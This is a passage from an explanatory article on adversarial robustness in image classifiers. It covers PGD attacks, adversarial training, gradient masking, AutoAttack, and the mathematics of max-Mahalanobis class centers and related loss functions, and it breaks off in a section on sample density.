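# Hypersphere embedding and max-Mahalanobis center losses for adversarially robust classifiers

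## What problem were these losses meant to solve?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers are neural networks. Since about 2013, researchers have known that a network that labels ordinary pictures almost perfectly can mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed the max-Mahalanobis losses and hypersphere embedding between 2018 and 2020 to make networks harder to fool in this way. Many defenses of the time cleaned up the input or added randomness to the network. The Tsinghua group instead changed the last layer, the small part of the network that turns its internal description of a picture into a score for each class.

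### The classifier and its usual loss

It helps to cut a classifier in two. The larger part is a feature extractor: many layers of computation that turn an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of perhaps a few hundred numbers, the feature. The smaller part is a linear layer. For each class $l$ it stores a weight vector $W_l$ and a number $b_l$, and it computes a score, the logit:

$$h_l = W_l^\top z + b_l.$$

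The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(h_l)}{\sum_k \exp(h_k)}.$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small, and the standard loss is softmax cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the true class $y$:

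$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -h_y + \log \sum_k \exp(h_k).$$

The cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 when the true class has probability 0.9, and about 2.3 when it has probability 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the predicted class the same but pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, an effect that has made the results of many robustness tests misleading.

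### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that lies close to a real image $x$ and that the classifier mislabels. "Close" needs a definition, and the usual one limits the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This means each color value may change by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Some papers write the budget as 0.031, which is nearly the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a given attack within the budget.

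Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack. If the attack fails on an image, the classifier may be robust on that image, or the attack may be too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of both testing and training. It assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's weights. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

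$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x^t,y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has left the allowed set $B(x)$ back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels and a maximum change of 8, so a pixel can reach the edge from its original value in four steps, while PGD-20 takes twenty steps in total.

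This is more than enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally and measured 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% on images attacked with PGD-20.

### Adversarial training and its price

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over the network's weights $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations $\delta$:

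$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD approximates it. The resulting method, PGD-AT, attacks the current batch of images at every training step, then updates the weights on the attacked versions.

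Whether PGD finds perturbations close enough to the worst case is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. The results support this conjecture without proving it, and PGD-AT is one of the few defenses of its time that later attacks weakened but did not break.

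Adversarial training with PGD is slow, though, because each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for one trained with seven PGD steps. Their variant uses the gradients from each weight update to update the perturbation as well, which cut the time to 785 minutes at about the same robust accuracy. So by 2019 most of the extra computation could be avoided, at least on small images.

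The drop in clean accuracy has been harder to eliminate. The seven-step network classified 87.25% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.01% for the ordinary one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The most robust model on that list reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, which is far better than anything available in 2018, but ordinary training still gives higher clean accuracy.

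TRADES, the other common form of adversarial training, makes the exchange explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the ordinary error and the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),f(x'))\Big],$$

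where $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities. The left term rewards correct labels on clean images. The right term penalizes predictions that change under attack, whatever the true label, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. (Other papers write the weight as $\lambda$ in place of $1/\lambda$.) When Zhang and colleagues raised $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.53% to 50.64% while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

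Some of this conflict can come from the data rather than the method. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which points lie on a line and the label flips every $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can push every one of them over a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, whether or not it is attacked. The conflict is presumably milder for photographs, but the toy case doesn't show how much milder.

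### Why claims of robustness kept failing

Researchers proposed many defenses meant to provide robustness without these drawbacks. Most of them failed under better attacks, often because they relied on gradient masking, which means that the network's gradient is useless to an attacker. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails against such a network even though there are adversarial examples all around the image.

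In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients. Some contained an operation with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so much computation together that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can work around each of these, for instance by replacing the operation that has no usable derivative with a smooth one when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh in part.

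Athalye and colleagues give a checklist for detecting gradient masking. A defense is suspect if a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or if an attacker without access to the weights does better than one who has them. It is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or if an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget does not reduce accuracy to zero.

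Nobody has to intend any of this. Softmax cross-entropy can mask gradients all by itself, as its derivative shows:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x h_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x h_i.$$

If the network gives the true class a probability very near 1, every coefficient here is very near 0, and computer arithmetic may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Large logits can cause this without making any decision more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues (2019). PGD almost always failed against the model as released, but it worked once all the logits were divided by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers. The problem still occurs in recent work. *Busting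 the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that were trained on voting data and whose confidence had saturated at 1 and 0.

The accepted answer is the adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defense. By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included something under that name. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they examined, using only known tools. Typically the original testers had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defense and had not fitted it to their own. Others had maximized a loss that could grow large without changing the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. They add that a failed evaluation does not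 prove the underlying idea worthless. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) still cut a new defense's accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget.

### AutoAttack

Careful adaptive attacks take expert time, and results from different experts are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if the classifier withstands all four.

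- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss. It tries to push the logit of a chosen wrong class $t$ above that of the true class, and repeats this for nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, where the two APGD attacks look for the most damaging change of an allowed size.
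- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes, looks only at the resulting class scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

The loss in targeted APGD-DLR deals directly with the problem of large logits. With $h_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th largest logit, it is

$$-\frac{h_y-h_t}{h_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(h_{(3)}+h_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Multiply every logit by a thousand and the factor cancels.

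Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 models show why the four attacks have to differ. The table covers TRADES, the model by Atzmon and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defense by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so that tiny changes in the input make the network's output jump. The perturbation budget is 0.031 for all three.

| Accuracy (%) | TRADES | Atzmon and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
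|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.92 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| APGD-CE | 55.28 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 53.10 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 53.45 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 59.43 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 53.08 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 56.43 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

On TRADES, the three gradient-based attacks nearly agree, and Square Attack, which uses less information, does worse, as expected when gradients guide attacks reliably. On the middle model, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples, but changing the loss halves the accuracy. On k-winners-take-all, FAB fails on every image while random search without gradients succeeds on most, which is the kind of result that Athalye and colleagues' checklist treats as a warning sign.

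On 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test. Its attacks are fixed and not adapted to the defense being tested, so a good AutoAttack score does not make an adaptive attack unnecessary.

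### Why look at the last layer?

In 2018, the one defense that held up was slow to train and reduced accuracy. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, pointed to the classifier on top of the network. They observed that researchers had put great effort into feature extractors but had mostly kept the same classifier, a linear layer with softmax, because it is simple and smooth. Earlier attempts to replace it with a support vector machine had brought only marginal gains and had not aimed mainly at robustness.

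Changing the last layer also adds almost nothing to training time. In the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the feature has 640 numbers, so a linear layer for ten classes has 6,410 weights and biases, out of tens of millions in the whole network. A new rule for that layer works with any feature extractor and can be combined with adversarial training. The layer's loss determines where the feature extractor learns to put the images of each class, so changing it can reshape the whole feature space.

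However, the attacker's gradient also passes through the last layer. A new last layer, or a new loss on top of it, changes the size of the logits and the loss gradient that PGD follows, so it may weaken the attack without making the network more robust. Proposals of this kind therefore need testing with adaptive attacks more than most defenses do.

Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and their coauthors developed three losses. Pang, Chao Du and Zhu presented MM-LDA at ICML 2018. It keeps softmax cross-entropy but computes it on distances to fixed class centers, which are placed as far apart as possible. Pang, Kun Xu, Yinpeng Dong, Du, Ning Chen and Zhu, of Tsinghua and the company RealAI, followed with the max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2020). This loss drops softmax from training and pulls each feature directly toward its class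 center. Pang, Xiao Yang, Dong, Xu, Zhu and Hang Su, all at Tsinghua, presented hypersphere embedding (HE) in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (NeurIPS 2020). HE has no fixed centers. It scales features and class weights to unit length and was designed as an addition to adversarial training.

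## Why place class centers as far apart as possible?

The 2018 argument for fixed class centers starts with ordinary classification, without an attacker. Suppose that the points of two classes form two Gaussian clouds, with different means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how wide the clouds are in each direction. The best boundary between them is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Two standard methods find it from labeled samples. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the means and the covariance, then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each class at each point. Logistic regression fits those probabilities directly, without modeling the clouds. With more than two classes, it becomes the softmax layer at the end of most neural network classifiers.

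Efron (1975) worked out what logistic regression loses by ignoring the clouds. The comparison looks at how far each method's error rate lies above the lowest achievable rate when there are many samples. Typically, logistic regression is between one half and two thirds as effective as LDA, so it needs one and a half to two times as many samples to do equally well. The exact ratio depends on the Mahalanobis distance between the two means:

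$$\Delta = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}.$$

This is the distance measured in units of the clouds' own spread. If the means are 10 apart and the clouds are round with a standard deviation of 5, the Mahalanobis distance is 2. If the standard deviation is 1, it is 10. For two equally common classes, Efron's formula, which Pang and colleagues restate, reduces to

$$\mathrm{Eff} = \Big(1+\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\Big)\,e^{-\Delta^2/8}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\varphi(x)}{\cosh(\Delta x/2)}\,dx,$$

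where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. The ratio is 0.99 at $\Delta=1$, 0.90 at $\Delta=2$ and only 0.34 at $\Delta=4$. LDA's advantage grows as the classes move apart.

Efron's result led Pang and colleagues to replace the softmax layer with LDA and to aim for a large Mahalanobis distance, but it applies only loosely to MM-LDA. Efron compared how well two methods learn a boundary from limited samples, and LDA does better because it estimates the means and covariance efficiently. MM-LDA fixes both in advance, so the claim about robustness needs a separate argument.

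### The distance from a sample to the boundary

A linear change of coordinates turns any shared covariance into the identity matrix. Each class then forms a round cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary Euclidean distance. If classes $i$ and $j$ are equally common, LDA's boundary between them is the flat surface halfway between their means.

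An attacker who wants to change a sample's label has to push it across this surface, and the shortest way is straight at it. The mean of the class lies $\Delta_{i,j}/2$ from the surface. A random sample of the class lies at that distance plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, so its distance is $d_{(i,j)}=|\Delta_{i,j}/2+g|$ with $g$ standard normal. The average of this quantity is Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper:

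$$\mathbb{E}[d_{(i,j)}]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta_{i,j}^2}{8}\Big)+\frac{\Delta_{i,j}}{2}\Big[1-2\Phi\Big(-\frac{\Delta_{i,j}}{2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$.

At $\Delta=0$ the clouds coincide, yet the expected distance is 0.80, because the formula takes an absolute value, so samples on the wrong side of the boundary add to the average just as those on the correct side do. As $\Delta$ grows, the expected distance approaches $\Delta/2$. It is 1.17 at $\Delta=2$, 2.02 at $\Delta=4$, and only about a ten-millionth above 5 at $\Delta=10$, where hardly any sample starts on the wrong side and the noise averages out. The derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\tfrac12[1-2\Phi(-\Delta/2)]$, which is never negative, so moving two centers apart never reduces the expected distance.

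For a classifier with many classes, Pang and colleagues define robustness as the smallest of these expected distances over all pairs of classes. When the centers are well apart, this robustness is very nearly half the smallest distance between any two centers. Maximizing it therefore means placing the $L$ class centers so that the closest two are as far apart as possible.

### The best arrangement

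The problem has no answer without a limit on length, since anyone could spread the centers further by scaling them up. Pang and colleagues therefore let $C$ be the largest squared length of any center, and they put the average of the centers at the origin. Theorem 3 states that half the smallest distance is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{LC}{2(L-1)}}.$$

The proof rests on the fact that the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average. Multiplying out the squared distances gives

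$$\min_{i\ne j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2\;=\;\frac{2}{L-1}\sum_i\|\mu_i\|^2-\frac{2}{L(L-1)}\Big\|\sum_i\mu_i\Big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2LC}{L-1}.$$

The bound is half the square root of the right-hand side. The sum of the centers enters with a minus sign and can only make the bound smaller, so putting their average at the origin does not reduce it.

The bound is exact only if every center has squared length $C$ and all pairs are equally far apart. Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, give a one-line way to find the angles for unit vectors, and it works for any length. Take the inner product of one center with the sum of all of them. The sum is zero, so $0=C+(L-1)\,\mu_i^\top\mu_j$, and therefore

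$$\mu_i^\top\mu_j=-\frac{C}{L-1}\qquad (i\neq j).$$

Centers with these inner products are the max-Mahalanobis centers. If there are two centers, they are at opposite ends of a line segment. Three centers form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

### Building the centers by hand

Pang and colleagues give a short procedure that fills in the coordinates one at a time. It starts with unit vectors and puts the first center on the first axis. For each later center $i$, it chooses coordinate $j$ so that the inner product with center $j$ comes out at $-1/(L-1)$:

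$$\mu_i(j)=-\frac{1+(L-1)\,\mu_i^\top\mu_j}{(L-1)\,\mu_j(j)},\qquad j=1,\dots,i-1.$$

Coordinate $i$ then takes whatever positive value brings the length to 1. At the end the procedure multiplies everything by $\sqrt C$.

For three classes in the plane, $L-1=2$, and the steps are:

1. The first center is $(1,0)$.
2. The second center starts at $(0,0)$. Its first coordinate is $-(1+0)/(2\cdot 1)=-\tfrac12$. Its second is $\sqrt{1-\tfrac14}=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\approx 0.87$.
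3. The third center also gets $-\tfrac12$ as its first coordinate. Its inner product with the second center is now $\tfrac14$, so its second coordinate is $-(1+2\cdot\tfrac14)/(2\cdot\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})=-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$. The length is already 1, so nothing is left for a third coordinate.

The three points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart as seen from the origin. With $C=100$, their coordinates are $(10,0)$, $(-5,8.66)$ and $(-5,-8.66)$. Each side is 17.32 long, so half the distance between two centers is 8.66, as Theorem 3 requires.

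Kasarla and colleagues build the same triangle recursively. To go from two classes to three, they put the new center on a new axis, shrink the old centers $1$ and $-1$ by a factor of 0.87, and shift them back by one half along the new axis. They add each further class the same way, with a different factor and shift.

The third coordinate was unnecessary because the centers of $L$ classes sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and together they span exactly $L-1$ dimensions. The arrangement is therefore possible only if $L$ is at most $p+1$, where $p$ is the number of values in the feature. For example, three points that are all the same distance apart cannot fit on a line. The limit is not a problem for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes need only nine dimensions, but a feature with 512 values is too small for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Kasarla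 and colleagues note that how best to separate an arbitrary number of classes in too few dimensions is still an open problem.

With ten classes and $C=100$, the setting that Pang and colleagues use in their experiments, neighboring centers are $\sqrt{2\cdot10\cdot100/9}\approx 14.9$ apart. The half-distance is 7.45 and the angle about 96 degrees. The angle is surprisingly close to 90. Giving each class an axis of its own, with centers of the same length, already puts every pair $\sqrt{2C}\approx14.1$ apart, so it is worth comparing the two arrangements:

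| Classes | Angle between centers | Distance between centers ($C=100$) | Gain over right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 20.0 | 41% |
| 3 | 120° | 17.3 | 22% |
| 4 | 109.5° | 16.3 | 15% |
| 10 | 96.4° | 14.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 90.6° | 14.2 | 0.5% |

For ten classes, the optimal arrangement is only 5% better than a trivial one, so any practical gain must come mostly from keeping every pair of classes well apart and from fixing the centers at all. Kasarla and colleagues have some evidence on fixing them, though only from tests without an attacker. They put a matrix of optimally spaced centers on top of a 32-layer residual network and kept it fixed during training, which raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.63% to 95.09%. On a version of the data in which some classes were very rare, accuracy rose from 56.98% to 69.70%. The results got worse when they let training adjust the matrix.

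The robustness measure also slightly overstates robustness, because it is calculated for one pair of classes at a time, while an attacker can choose the nearest of nine boundaries for each sample. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, with $C=100$, the average distance from a sample to its nearest boundary is about 6.4, compared with 7.45 for the measure.

### How MM-LDA uses the centers

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that photographs do not form Gaussian clusters in pixel space, so they have the network create the clusters. Generative models had shown that a network can turn Gaussian noise into realistic images, so a network should also be able to map images to a Gaussian distribution. Pang's lecture slides, *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, list this as the second inspiration for the method, alongside Efron's result.

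MM-LDA assumes that the feature $z$ of an image of class $k$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and identity covariance. Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\pi_k\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_k\|^2\big)}{\sum_i \pi_i\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_i\|^2\big)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of images in class $k$. The loss is the usual $-\log p_y$. Before training, the procedure above computes the centers once. Each training step then computes features for a batch of images, evaluates the loss and updates the feature extractor, while the centers stay where they are. With equal class shares, the network's answer is the class with the nearest center.

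Others had combined LDA with deep networks, but without fixed centers. *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer, 2015) estimates the class means and covariances from the features of each batch, and trains the network to increase class separation in the directions where it is weakest. It needs batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to keep those estimates stable. Wan and colleagues (2018) also model the features as Gaussian clouds, but train the means and covariances along with the network. Pang computes the centers in advance so that Theorem 3 applies to them.

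Written out, the formula is more familiar than it looks. Since $\|z-\mu_k\|^2=\|z\|^2-2\mu_k^\top z+C$, and since $\|z\|^2$ and $C$ are the same for every class, both cancel. With equal class shares,

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\mu_k^\top z)}{\sum_i\exp(\mu_i^\top z)}.$$

This is an ordinary softmax layer with its weights frozen at the centers and its biases at zero. MM-LDA is otherwise the same as standard training.

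Because of the cancellation, the loss keeps falling as $z$ moves outward toward its class center and past it, so nothing holds the features in a round cloud around the center. This weakens the argument, because the theorems are about Gaussian features and the loss does not produce them. Pang and colleagues derive their loss from a longer expression whose second term, $-\log P(z)$, would penalize features that do not fit the Gaussian model. They drop this term by assuming that the features already have the right overall distribution, and they argue from their test results that the mismatch does no harm in practice.

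The trained networks indeed depart from the model. If test features followed unit Gaussians around centers 14.9 apart, the classifier would mislabel fewer than one image in a trillion. The actual error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 8.04%. In a two-dimensional plot of the features of 1,000 test images, the cat and dog clusters also lay close together, although their centers are as far apart as any other pair. (Plots of this kind distort distances, so this is only a hint.)

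The only new setting is $C$. If it is small, the Gaussian clouds overlap. At $C=1$, half the distance between two centers is 0.75, and about 23% of samples from a pair of classes would fall closer to the wrong center. Pang and colleagues warn that if $C$ is large, the network's weights grow sharply during training and the network overfits. They chose $C=100$ by cross-validation on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the value reflects ordinary accuracy rather than robustness.

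### From features to pixels

The reasoning so far concerns distances between features, but the attacker changes pixels. Pang and colleagues write that the best robustness in feature space "further results in better robustness in the input space". They give no bound for this step, which is the weakest in the argument.

What is missing is a limit on how much the network stretches small changes. The feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

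$$\|z(x')-z(x)\|\le K\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for all pairs of images. A perturbation of length $r$ then moves the feature by at most $Kr$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn this into a guarantee that fits fixed centers exactly. No perturbation $\delta$ of an image of class $y$ can change its label if, for every other class $i$,

$$h_y-h_i\;\ge\;K\,\|W_y-W_i\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

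In MM-LDA the weight vectors are the class centers. For a feature exactly on its own center, the difference between the logits is $LC/(L-1)\approx111$, and the weight vectors are 14.9 apart. The ratio is 7.45, which is again half the distance between the centers. The image is safe as long as $K\|\delta\|$ stays below 7.45.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values. If an attacker changes all of them by the full 8/255, the perturbation has length $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255\approx1.74$. A guarantee at the class center therefore needs

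$$K<\frac{7.45}{1.74}\approx4.3.$$

For an average sample of the Gaussian model, 6.4 from its nearest boundary, the limit falls to about 3.7.

There is little reason to expect such small values in ordinary networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest stretch at the training points of a small fully connected network and found that it grew 63-fold during training. It grew similarly when they trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the stretch was greatest near the decision boundary, which an attacker tries to push inputs across.

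Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, illustrate this with a single CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer residual network gave the true class a logit 10.2 higher than the runner-up, but a perturbation of length at most 0.07 erased that lead. The usual limit on perturbation length is 1.74, about 25 times as large. They conclude that a large margin does not indicate robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

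Choosing a larger $C$ does not solve the problem. If two training images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart in pixel space and the network maps each exactly to its center, then $K$ is at least $\Delta/D$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the centers. The guarantee requires $K$ to be below $\Delta/(2\cdot1.74)$. Both limits grow in proportion to $\sqrt C$, so $C$ cancels, and the guarantee can hold only if the images are more than 3.5 apart, regardless of the choice of centers. Doubling a network's features along with its centers leaves its decision boundaries in pixel space unchanged.

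A larger $C$ does affect attacks, however. At a class center with $C=100$, each wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-111}$, or $10^{-48}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A large $C$ can thus cause gradient masking while also making the feature-space margin look large.

A Lipschitz constant below 4.3 is sufficient for MM-LDA to be safe, but not necessary. Only the stretch near the image matters, and only in directions that lead toward a boundary. An attacker who can change each pixel value by a limited amount covers the full length of 1.74 only by changing every value by the maximum. Computed constants are also usually far too high, so a network without a guarantee may still be fairly robust. The easy method multiplies the constants of the individual layers. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that this product exceeded the largest stretch they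 measured by about 40 orders of magnitude. On a small network without special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee safety only up to a median length of 0.012, while the smallest adversarial perturbations they found had a median length of 0.97.

Some later methods deal with the stretch directly. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and add a corresponding amount to the logits of all wrong classes. The loss is then small only when the true class leads by enough to guarantee a chosen level of robustness. On photographs of house numbers, under an attack that searches for short perturbations, accuracy at a perturbation length of 0.5 was 55.11%, compared with 20.98% for a network trained with ordinary weight decay. Clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%. More recent designs limit the Lipschitz constant through the network's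 architecture, typically by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters.

Brau and colleagues point out that limiting the stretch is not enough by itself either, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant and small margins gives guarantees close to zero. A proof of robustness needs both limited stretch and large margins, and MM-LDA provides only the margins. Its loss does not limit how far a change in the pixels can move a feature, so whether the wide spacing of the centers protects actual images has to be tested experimentally.

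## Why replace softmax cross-entropy with distance to a fixed center?

MM-LDA places the class centers far apart, but its loss allows features to lie almost anywhere on the correct side of a boundary. In 2020, Pang and colleagues kept the centers and replaced the loss. Their new argument was that robust classifiers may need more training images than the usual datasets contain. They hoped to compensate by packing the features of the existing images closely together.

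### How many samples robust learning needs

The argument starts from a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) about a toy problem with two classes. An input of class $y=\pm1$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$. The entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ that grows like $d^{1/4}$, so any single entry of $x$ is mostly noise. Even so, one labeled sample is enough to build a good ordinary classifier, which sets $w=yx$ and labels a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w^\top x'$. Its error is very likely to be at most 1%, because the weak evidence from all $d$ entries adds up.

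An attacker who may change every entry by $\epsilon$ can shift the score $w^\top x'$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. With one sample this comes to roughly $\epsilon d\sigma$, while the useful part of the score is only about $d$. Averaging $n$ samples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and most of the attacker's shift with it. The classifier therefore becomes robust once $n$ exceeds roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which means

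$$n\gtrsim\epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many samples are enough, up to a constant factor and for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer, because below about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ samples the robust error stays near one half, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with photographs. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on the test set it correctly classified about 87% of clean images and only 47% of attacked ones. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

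More data is the obvious remedy, and Pang's slides list extra labeled and unlabeled images as two ways to get it. Because new images can be expensive, Pang and colleagues looked for a way to use the existing ones better. The loss influences where a training image's feature lies, even though the image's position in pixel space is fixed. They reason that if the features of a class lie close together, each one has enough neighbors for robust learning in that region. They offer this step as an intuition and do not prove it.

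### Sample density under softmax losses

Density is a count divided by a volume, as in physics. For a feature $z$ with loss $c$, Pang and colleagues take the region $\Delta B$ of feature space in which the loss lies between $c$ and $c+\Delta c$. With $\Delta N$ for the number of training features in that region, the sample density is

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)=\frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}.$$

The region is chosen on the assumption that training moves features only to lower the loss, so the density should vary mainly from one loss level to the next and stay roughly constant along each level.

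Softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{h_i-h_y}\Big).$$

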